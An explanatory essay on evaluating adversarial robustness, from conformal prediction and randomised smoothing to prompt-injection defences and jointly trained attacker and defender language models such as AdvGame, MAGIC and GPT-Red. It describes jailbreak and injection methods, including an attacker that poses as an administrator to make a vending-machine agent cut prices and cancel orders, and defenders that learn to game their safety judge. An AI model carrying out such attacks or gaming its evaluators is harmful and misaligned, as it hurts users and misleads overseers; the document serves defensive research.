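Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) filled in a payoff table by experiment in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*. Their classifiers use conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The developer uses labelled calibration images to set a threshold so that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. A classifier could meet that target by listing almost every label, so smaller sets are more useful. The payoff is the average number of labels in the set, which the defender minimises and the attacker maximises.

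The 90% target holds only if the calibration images resemble the images that arrive later, and an attack breaks this resemblance. Luo and colleagues therefore calibrate each defence separately under five attacks, one of which leaves the images unchanged, and keep the most cautious of the five thresholds. This threshold can require many more labels per image. On unaltered images of colon tissue in nine classes, an undefended network needs 2.19 labels on average if the developer knows that nobody will attack, and 8.05 if the threshold has to allow for all five attacks.

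The game has six defences: the undefended network, three networks each trained against a different attack, and two combinations of networks. The table gives the average set sizes for the three adversarially trained networks. The SPSA attack estimates gradients by querying the model, and the CW attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

| Network trained against | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | CW |
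|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FGSM** | 2.22 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| **PGD** | 2.10 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.49 |
| **SPSA** | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 2.64 |

FGSM is the worst attack on the SPSA-trained network, and none of the six defences has smaller sets than this network under FGSM. This attack and defence therefore form a pure equilibrium, with a value of 2.85 labels. On fresh test images, the same pair had a value of 2.87. Picking one of the six defences at random would give about 3.8 labels against FGSM.

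The next-best defence, one of the combinations, averaged 2.89 labels under FGSM. Similar averages in the study have a margin of error of about 0.04, so the experiment estimates the game's value more reliably than it identifies the best defence.

The larger uncertainty comes from the list of attacks. In this game the attacker computes every perturbation on the undefended network and applies it to whichever defence is running. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks computed on undefended models work less well on defended ones. An attacker who worked directly on the SPSA-trained network could probably force larger sets, or push the share of sets that contain the correct label below 90%. In the table, FGSM does more damage to that network than PGD does, even though FGSM takes only one step, which may be a sign of this problem.

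In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They acknowledge that their proof covers only the best adversary "within the defined attack space".

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) says that anyone who proposes a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it. A standard gradient attack may fail only because the defence has made gradients useless to the attacker, even though adversarial examples remain. If the developer later changes the defence, the old attack is no longer adaptive and someone has to design a new one.

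Athalye and colleagues also advise evaluators to use the result of the best attack on each image. Suppose two attacks each fool 30 of 100 images, with no overlap. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image lowers it to 40%.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, many of which failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. Adaptive testing then became more common, but developers were often poor at attacking their own work. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that Tramèr and three co-authors circumvented thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, and concluded that attacks work better when they are designed by hand for a specific defence.

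*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a warning sign in the original evaluation of one defence. The adaptive attack did about as well as an attack that ignored the defence, although knowledge of the defence should almost always help a lot. This suggested a problem with the attack, which turned out to average several finished perturbations, each from a search that was ineffective against this defence. The defence's developers had looked for a best response and missed it, so the result they reported was against a weaker opponent.

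### Twelve defences for language models

The same pattern recurred in language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, so that it acts against its user. Many developers tested their defences on a fixed list of known attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's Gemini models, accepts such tests as a baseline but recommends letting the attacker optimise against the defence being tested.

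Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this for twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four methods with large budgets:

- In a search attack, a language model revised its attempts after seeing the results, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- In a reinforcement-learning attack, an attacking model learned from 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case.
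- A gradient attack, which they used on only one defence, adjusted the text to raise the chance of a harmful answer.
- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Against most of the defences, the attacker eventually reached its goal in more than 90% of test cases. For one method of training models to resist injections, this attack success rate was 2% on a fixed list and 96% under the search attack.

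The next table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are separate detectors. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The last column gives the share of the user's tasks the system completes.

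| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| **Spotlighting** | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| **Sandwiching** | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| **PromptGuard** | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| **MELON** | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| **PIGuard** | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The fixed attack makes MELON and PIGuard look perfect. It also makes the undefended model look 70% secure, although the search attack succeeded in every case. PIGuard was the hardest to beat, but with it, the system completed only about half as many tasks.

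The results were less one-sided for GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also produce high success rates against this model. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The search attack was not a best response either. On 29 scenarios that both the search and human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search.

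Contestants attacked one Gemini 2.5 Pro setup protected by MELON, and 0.4% of their submissions worked. At that rate, an attacker who made 800 independent attempts would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

All these results are upper bounds on what the tested defences guarantee. They put no upper limit on the value, because finding twelve weak defences doesn't prove that every defence is weak. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the system decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not succeed against them. Instructions hidden in that text can't add an action, so the security follows from how the system works, as with a certificate. However, these designs suit only a limited set of tasks, because many tasks require a system to read something before deciding what to do.

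### Turning a detector into a classifier

Some claims are suspicious even before anyone attacks the defence. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows how to check claims about detectors that reject altered images. Such a detector succeeds on an image at distance ε if it accepts and correctly labels the original, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

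Given this detector, one can define a classifier that never rejects anything. When an input arrives, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that point. If an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2, the classifier is always right:

1. The original image is within ε/2 of the input, and the detector accepts it, so the search finds at least one point.
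2. Any point in the search region is at most ε/2 from the input, and the input is at most ε/2 from the original. The point is therefore within ε of the original, so if the detector accepts it, its label is correct.

Nobody could run this search on real images because there are too many points to check. But the argument shows that the classifier exists, and building it needs no more training data than building the detector. A detector that succeeds on 90% of images at a budget of 16/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255.

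Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. This doesn't disprove the claims, since much better classifiers may be possible. But if a modest change to a network seems to imply such a breakthrough, a weak attack is the more likely explanation.

### A standard suite of attacks

Designing an attack by hand for every defence takes time and makes results hard to compare. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to give image classifiers a common test. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one tries random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. The random attack needs no gradients, so it can succeed when a defence makes gradients uninformative.

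AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, which follows the advice to use the best attack on each image. The share of images it counts as robust is an upper bound on the network's guaranteed accuracy. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, so it compares similar networks fairly but doesn't replace an attack designed for an unusual defence.

Robey and colleagues describe AutoAttack as state of the art but highly heuristic. Their own attack, BETA, gives results close to AutoAttack's, which is reassuring because the two have different objectives. But both search by local steps, so they could miss the same adversarial examples.

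### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing produces certificates even for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It differs from Pal and Vidal's smoothing and works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Have the network label each noisy copy, and output the most common label.
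3. Estimate p, the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.

If p is more than half, no change with a total size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the output. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and the total size of a change is the distance between images that Dai and colleagues used.

The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals. An attacker who changes the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the share of copies with the original label can't fall far. After a shift of size d, that share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This bound stays above half as long as d is less than R.

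If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, then R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The developer can't measure p exactly, so the certificate uses a cautious estimate. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.993%, which gives R = 1.9. The formula is exact, but because p is estimated, the certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

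The usual CIFAR-10 budget limits the change to each pixel value instead of the total change. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a total change of 1.74. To certify an image against this, a developer using σ = 0.5 needs p to be at least 99.975%. With σ = 1, about 96% is enough, but the stronger noise makes images harder to recognise. For per-value budgets, developers usually calculate how far each layer can move the output instead.

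Certificates also don't cover attackers who exceed the budget. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* mentions the "Shadow Attack", which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences. Its changes exceed the certified budget but are still hard for a person to notice, so it evades the defences without contradicting their proofs.

### Tested and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

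At the usual budget of 8/255, tested accuracy is much higher than certified accuracy. In 2024, Amini and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack with the MeanSparse method, up from an earlier record of 73.71%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have both a correct prediction and a certificate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reached about 40% in 2022 with a network designed to be easier to certify. Researchers may have improved on both figures since.

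These two results describe different networks, so the 35 points between them are not a margin of error for the value. The first network's guarantee is at most 75.28%, and a stronger attack could show that it is lower. The second network's guarantee is at least 40%, apart from sampling error, so the value is also at least 40%.

The value could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. Neither result shows that it is below 75%, because some other network might do better, and the exact transport bounds don't rule out perfect accuracy on the training images at this budget.

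Gaining another percentage point or two of accuracy under AutoAttack changes neither end of this range. Better proof methods could raise the lower end without any change to the networks, since a network may be robust on images where the proof fails. Lowering the upper end would require an attack strategy that causes errors in every classifier.

### What a finite test can miss

Suppose a company makes 1,000 independent attack attempts, drawn at random from what it expects attackers to do, and none succeeds. The true success rate per attempt may still be above zero. If the rate is s, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − s)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when s is about 0.3%, so the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below that.

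If the true success rate is 0.3%, an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. If the company's 1,000 attempts are variations on one idea, they are not independent, and the test supports a much weaker conclusion.

Sample size also matters when attacks succeed. A robust accuracy of 75% on 10,000 test images has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues used 80 test cases for their search attack on prompt injections, so the 71% success rate against PIGuard has a margin of about 10 points. This estimate is precise enough to refute a claim of near-zero success, but not to rank defences that differ by a few points.

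A larger sample reduces only this random error. If the company tests its old mixture on a million files from A1 and A2, it will measure a detection rate very close to 66%, but it won't learn that the rate against A3 is 42%.

### Measuring a value

Anyone who wants to report the value of a game from tests, as opposed to the result of one attack on one defence, has to do four things:

1. State which attacks and which defences the game allows, including the perturbation budget, the false alarm rate and what the attacker can observe.
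2. Search hard for a best response on both sides. One team looks for a better attack on the final defence, and another looks for a better defence against the final attack strategy.
3. Report both results and the gap between them.
4. Repeat the measurements on data that nobody used to choose the strategies.

Suppose the company keeps its old mixture of detectors, and attackers still use A1 70% of the time and A2 30% of the time. The attacking team finds A3, which lowers the detection rate to 42%. The defending team finds no detector that catches more than 66% of the attackers' current mixture. The company can report that the game's value is between 42% and 66%, a duality gap of 24 points. If both sides adopt the new equilibrium, both searches return 45% and the gap closes.

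As with the double oracle method, a small gap is convincing only if the searches were good. Before anyone found A3, the company would have reported a gap of zero around a value that was 21 points too high. Weak searches always make the gap look smaller than it is, because they miss improvements one side could have made. The report should therefore say how many attempts each team made, how much computation it used and what it knew about the other side's strategy.

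The company also needs fresh data because, if it picks the best of many mixtures and scores it on the same files, the score will be too high on average. The lowest error calculated from a sample is too low for the same reason. Luo and colleagues avoided this by using a quarter of their held-out images to set the thresholds, a quarter to fill in the payoff table and half to test the strategy derived from the table. Where possible, the final attack should also be run by people who didn't build the defence, since developers who have spent months blocking the attacks they know are likely to overlook the same attacks in testing that they overlooked in development.

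## Attacker and defender language models trained together

A team that attacks a finished model finds weaknesses one at a time, and the developer has to fix each one and test again. Several groups now find and fix weaknesses during training, with one language model learning to write attacks while another learns to resist them. This is adversarial training with prompts instead of images, and parts of the game used for images don't apply to prompts.

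An image attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, but no such number measures how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Adding "don't" to a request reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, instead limit the attacker by meaning, using a language model to judge whether the rewritten request still asks for the same thing. Training also penalizes the attacker for drifting away from ordinary readable text. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, mostly limit where the attacker can write. The attacker may alter one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files.

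The payoff also requires a judge. An image comes with a correct label, but a reply has to be judged harmful or harmless, and training involves far too many replies for people to judge.

A defender that refuses every request is useless, so developers also include harmless requests in the training and reward the defender for answering them.

### One round of training

In AdvGame, the system that Paulus and colleagues built at Meta, one round goes as follows:

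1. Draw a seed request with a label, harmful or harmless. A harmful seed might ask for an email that tricks someone into revealing a password.
2. The attacker sees the seed and its label and writes two new versions. One might present the email as material for a staff training course.
3. The judge checks that each version still asks for the same thing. If only one does, the other loses automatically.
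4. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and writes two replies to each version.
5. The judge picks the better reply to each version. For a harmful seed, this is the one that better steers the user towards safe, related information. For a harmless seed, it is the more helpful one.
6. The judge compares the two versions by their winning replies. For a harmful seed, the attacker's better version is the one that got more compliance. For a harmless seed, it is the one that got more deflection.
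7. Both models update to make their winning texts more likely and their losing texts less likely.

Without the check in step 3, the attacker could trick the judge by turning a harmless question about cooking into a harmless one about gardening. The defender would answer the gardening question properly, but the judge, which is given the original seed and not the rewritten prompt, would wrongly rate the answer as evasive.

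The update in step 7 uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO. If π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, the loss for a winning text w and a losing text l is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 0.1 in AdvGame. At the start π equals π_ref, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers it to 0.63.

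Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, score each reply separately instead of comparing two. The defender gains 1 point if the judge labels its reply safe and loses 1 otherwise. It gains another half point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses half a point for doing the opposite. For each prompt the defender writes four replies, and training compares each reward rᵢ with the group:

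$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Suppose the four replies to a harmful request are two refusals, a safe reply that doesn't refuse, and a harmful answer. Their rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5, so the values of A are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training then makes the refusals more likely and the harmful answer less likely. If all four replies earn the same reward, the defender learns nothing from that prompt.

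With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender in this scheme averages 1 point if it refuses everything, 0 if it answers everything, and 1.5 if it handles every request correctly. The extra half point over refusing everything gives the defender an incentive to answer harmless requests.

### Four designs

Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one model as both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. The model rewrites a request as the attacker and replies to the rewrite as the defender, and training in both roles updates the same weights. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks will necessarily be unsafe as a defender, so their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

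MAGIC also uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Wen and colleagues first teach the attacker 20 rewriting strategies, such as role play and deliberate misspelling, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. They then train the defender and the attacker in turn, switching every 15 steps. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, introduces AdvGRPO, which switches every 10 steps. Its judge scores the attacker separately on the quality of its prompt and on the reply the prompt provokes.

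All four groups of researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the defender. The next table gives its results before and after training. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest contain disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains jailbreaks that people shared online. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

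| System | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-RedTeam** | 69.6% → 41.1% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 100% → 98.4% |
| **AdvGame** | 69.6% → 8.5% | 38.6% → 1.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
| **MAGIC** | 70.1% → 19.8% | 36.5% → 2.3% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| **AdvGRPO** | 85.9% → 21.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

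The first two rows come from Paulus and colleagues, and the other two from the developers of each system. Every row starts from the same model, but its initial score on WildJailbreak varies by 16 points because the researchers used different judges and test procedures. Bullwinkel and colleagues still compare their results directly with AdvGame figures from the earlier paper. The table is good evidence that AdvGame produces a more robust defender than Self-RedTeam, since one group measured both and found a large difference. Because the other results were measured differently, the table is a poor basis for ranking AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO.

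The comparison with Self-RedTeam also doesn't show which feature of AdvGame helped, because the two differ in their weights, payoffs, judge and update method.

The loss of usefulness also depends on the model. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

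Results also vary with the random seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained AdvGRPO with three seeds, and attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. When they skipped the attacker's preliminary training, the average rose to 32.1% and the standard deviation to 16.9 points. They explain that an untrained attacker rarely succeeds, so nearly all the defender's replies earn the same reward, which gives the defender little to learn from.

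### Winning with gibberish

Paulus and colleagues object that a zero-sum game rewards the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish. Gibberish is neither a good deflection of a harmful request nor a helpful answer to a harmless one, so the defender scores badly in both cases and the attacker scores well. Confusing the defender may be easier than getting it to do something harmful, and the defender would then get little training against real jailbreaks.

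For a harmful request, suppose the judge gives 1 point for a perfect deflection and 1 for full compliance:

| Reply to a harmful request | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deflects** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Complies** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Gibberish** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For harmful requests, a zero-sum attacker gets the same reward whether the defender produces gibberish or a harmful answer. AdvGame rewards the attacker only when the defender complies, so gibberish brings no more reward than a deflection. For harmless requests, AdvGame rewards the attacker only when the defender deflects, so gibberish again brings no reward.

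The argument is correct for these payoffs, but the problem is how they score gibberish, not that the game is zero-sum. MAGIC's main rewards for the two players are also exact opposites, but a judge would probably label gibberish safe, so a gibberish reply to a harmful request would earn the defender 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 for a refusal and −1.5 for a harmful answer. The attacker would therefore do better from gibberish than from a refusal, but much better from a real jailbreak.

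Under AdvGame's solution, the payoffs no longer sum to a constant, so the game has no single value that each side can secure, and an equilibrium attack success rate isn't a guarantee.

### Errors by the judge

Training rewards any output the judge scores well, including outputs it scores well by mistake. The results for MAGIC suggest how large this effect can be. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as the judge in training and in most of their tests, but they also ran some tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. On 320 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the two judges gave nearly the same attack success rate for the original Qwen2.5-7B: 25.0% with Qwen3Guard and 25.6% with GPT-4o.

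After training, the rates were 1.9% with Qwen3Guard as judge and 13.4% with GPT-4o, reductions of more than 90% and about half, respectively. The test settings may have differed in small ways. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer scale, but GPT-4o counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the top score for harm. The gap probably arose because the defender learned to write replies that Qwen3Guard in particular classifies as safe.

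An attacker can also exploit the judge. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender has instructions never to output Unicode symbols, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The program that checks the output counts the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker wins without getting the defender to do anything that matters.

Paulus and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced AdvGame's comparisons with a judge that scores each reply separately. Both players' reward curves looked better, but safety and usefulness on the benchmarks got worse. They conclude that their models could exploit the scoring judge more easily, though they don't claim this holds for every judge.

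Judge errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is s, the judge recognises a share t of harmful replies, and it wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the measured rate is

$$st + (1-s)f$$

With s = 2%, t = 90% and f = 3%, the measured rate is 4.7%, and most of that is false alarms. If s were zero, the measured rate would still be 3%. A judge with a low false alarm rate that misses most harmful replies would instead make a weak defender look strong.

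### A theorem about safe replies

Wen and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for MAGIC. They model it as a sequential game in which the attacker sends a prompt and the defender then replies. Their solution concept is the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

The theorem assumes that for every prompt the defender has some safe reply available, such as a refusal, whose reward is at least zero. It concludes that at equilibrium the defender never gives an unsafe reply, meaning one with a negative reward. The proof is short:

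1. For any prompt, the best available reply has a reward of at least zero, because the refusal already does.
2. If the defender gave any worse reply with positive probability, it could raise its average reward by always giving the best one.
3. An optimal defender therefore gives only the best replies, and all of these are safe.

Wen and colleagues present this guarantee as stronger than Self-RedTeam's, which covers only the average reward for each prompt. A defender that earns 1.5 on nine replies and −1.5 on the tenth has a positive average but is unsafe 10% of the time. But on prompts the attacker sends, an ordinary Nash equilibrium already rules this out, because the defender would gain by dropping the unsafe reply. Subgame perfection extends the result to prompts the attacker does not send.

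The first assumption is easy to satisfy. Under MAGIC's rewards, any reply that the judge labels safe earns at least 0.5, so a refusal always qualifies. The second assumption, that the defender responds optimally to every prompt, is much harder to satisfy. If a defender always picks the best reply and a safe one is always available, its replies will unsurprisingly be safe. But the theorem gives no reason to think that training produces such a defender.

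It didn't in the experiments. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench for the original Qwen2.5-7B and for MAGIC's defender, as judged by GPT-4o. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise prompts over several attempts, and AutoDAN-turbo builds a library of strategies.

| Attack | Original model | MAGIC's defender |
|---|---|---|
| **PAIR** | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| **TAP** | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| **AutoDAN-turbo** | 75.0% | 54.7% |

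In another test, an attacker tried ten strategies for each of 158 harmful requests, in conversations of up to three turns. At least one strategy succeeded against MAGIC's defender for 85.4% of the requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model. Individual attempts against the defender succeeded 43.0% of the time. Training made the model more robust, but the model is still far from an equilibrium at which no attack succeeds.

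A language model that samples its replies can't meet the theorem's conclusion exactly anyway, since it gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. AdvGame's equilibrium allows for this because the defender pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The optimal probability of a reply y with reward R(y) is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 70% of the time, and a safe reply gets a reward 1 higher than a harmful one. If β is 0.1, the odds of a harmful reply fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so its probability falls to about 0.01%. AdvGame doesn't use explicit rewards, so the actual difference in reward is unknown, but a measured attack success rate of 8.5% suggests that the trained defender is far from this ideal.

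Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium by solving for the defender's best reply to each prompt separately. However, their solution lets the reply depend on the original request and its label, which the defender doesn't see in training. This matters if an attacker can turn a harmful request and a harmless one into the same prompt. For example, a criminal and a student might use exactly the same words to ask how a virus avoids antivirus software. Refusing would avoid helping the criminal, but it would also deny the student an answer. The defender's best reply therefore depends on how often the attacker sends each kind of request, as it does for a classifier that sees a cat and a dog merged into one picture.

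### GPT-Red and its defenders

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production GPT-5 models. Its main purpose is to find prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues describe each round of its training as follows:

1. The training software draws an ordinary task, such as finding a document, and picks a defender to carry it out.
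2. It chooses a place for the attack, usually a tool response, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits its final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, which earn nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
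7. Both models update.

The attacker's and defender's rewards in such agent tasks are usually not exact opposites. A defender that ignores an attack but fails at its task has not done well, but GPT-Red gains nothing from the failure.

GPT-Red tests drafts of its attacks in a harness, the software that connects it to its tools. One tool is a terminal for writing and editing files. Another runs the defender on a draft and returns the result, often with the defender's full transcript and the probabilities it assigned to its words. In one test, GPT-Red found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Wallace and colleagues also tested the harness with an attacker with no special training. For the same number of queries, this attacker succeeded more often when it refined one attack step by step than when it made independent attempts.

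GPT-Red trained against a population of defenders because attackers with only one opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks. AdvGRPO, which trains against a single defender, has the same problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why its defender does poorly on DAN, and two published remedies didn't solve the problem. In an early GPT-Red experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one defender didn't always beat the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Like the growing list of opponents in the double oracle method, a population also requires a new attack to do more than beat the latest defender.

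The trained attacker succeeded more often than human contestants on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, with the older GPT-5.1 as the defender. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It achieved its other two goals too, one of which was to cancel another customer's order.

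### Attackers and defenders from different stages

In a separate, smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and the defender throughout training, then ran every saved attacker against every saved defender. The results can show whether the players are cycling through the same strategies. In the detector game, an attacker that switches from A2 to A1 lowers its success rate against D1 from 90% to 10%. If training followed that cycle, later attackers would often do worse against earlier defenders.

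Early attackers were poor, and later ones were almost always better against every defender, early or late. This is good evidence that the attacker was improving and not just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. But the table includes only attacks that this attacker learned, so it can't show how the defender would do against others.

Wen and colleagues made a similar table for MAGIC and concluded that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium, but another of their results suggests otherwise. They compared MAGIC's trained attacker with the untrained model it started from on 600 harmful requests, with one attempt per request. Training raised attack success against the original Qwen2.5-7B from 37.3% to 58.0%. Against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%.

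That difference of 1.5 points could be chance, but at equilibrium no other attacker should do better against the defender than the trained one. The attacks in the HarmBench tests above succeeded far more often against the same defender, though they used other requests and more attempts. Training may stop making progress only because the attacker no longer finds new attacks, even if stronger ones exist.

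### What the 4% for GPT-5.6 means

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, a later production model. GPT-Red generated attacks, and the developers added them to GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues report several tests of the result:

- They kept back the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, along with some whole datasets and all attacks on coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these groups.
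- They reran the human attacks from the prompt injection contest. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, apart from one that the judge had wrongly counted as a success.
- They let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in new exercises modelled on the same contest. Its attack success rate was below 4%.

GPT-Red trained against defenders up to and including GPT-5.5. The third test was adaptive in the sense that GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but Wallace and colleagues don't report training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6.

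The 4% therefore measures how well one strong attacker does against a model trained on its attacks. The best possible attacker would do at least as well, and there are reasons to expect it to do much better. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a single fixed defender. They report, without giving figures, that these attackers did better than GPT-Red against the defender they had trained on but worse against other models. This implies that GPT-Red is weaker against each particular defender than it could be, because it was trained to do well against many.

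The figure is also an average over attempts, so at 4%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. But real attackers may not get such detailed feedback, and they would also face protections outside the model, which OpenAI left out of this test.

In the first test, nearly half of the fixed attacks in the worst group succeeded, even though they could not adapt to GPT-5.6. This is consistent with the 4%, because the developers had selected some of these attacks for their strength and the tasks were different. But it shows that the 4% applies to one kind of scenario and shouldn't be used as a measure of the model's general robustness.

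### Four readings of robustness

People who report on jointly trained models use "robustness" for results from at least four kinds of test. The detector game shows how far these results can differ. Suppose the company has settled on D2, and its training partner now uses A2 but used A1 in an earlier version. Human attackers wrote their files when the company still ran D1, so they used A2, which D1 almost never catches. Nobody has yet discovered A3.

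| Test | Attack on D2 | Attack success | Where researchers report such a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training curve** | A2 | 20% | AdvGame, AdvGRPO, GPT-Red |
| **Play between checkpoints** | A1 | 40% | MAGIC, GPT-Red |
| **Held-out human attacks** | A2 | 20% | GPT-5.6, and DAN for the smaller systems |
| **New attacker trained against the frozen defender** | A3 | 60% | GPT-4.1, in the work on AdvGRPO |

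A training curve shows how often the current attacker succeeds against the current defender. In GPT-Red's smaller experiment, attack success rose when the attacker found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. A low point on such a curve can mean either that the defender is strong or that the attacker hasn't yet found its next effective strategy.

Attacks written by people rather than by the attacker model can expose blind spots that the attacker and defender share. But rerunning old human attacks only repeats what worked on earlier models, and Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks can make a weak defence look nearly perfect.

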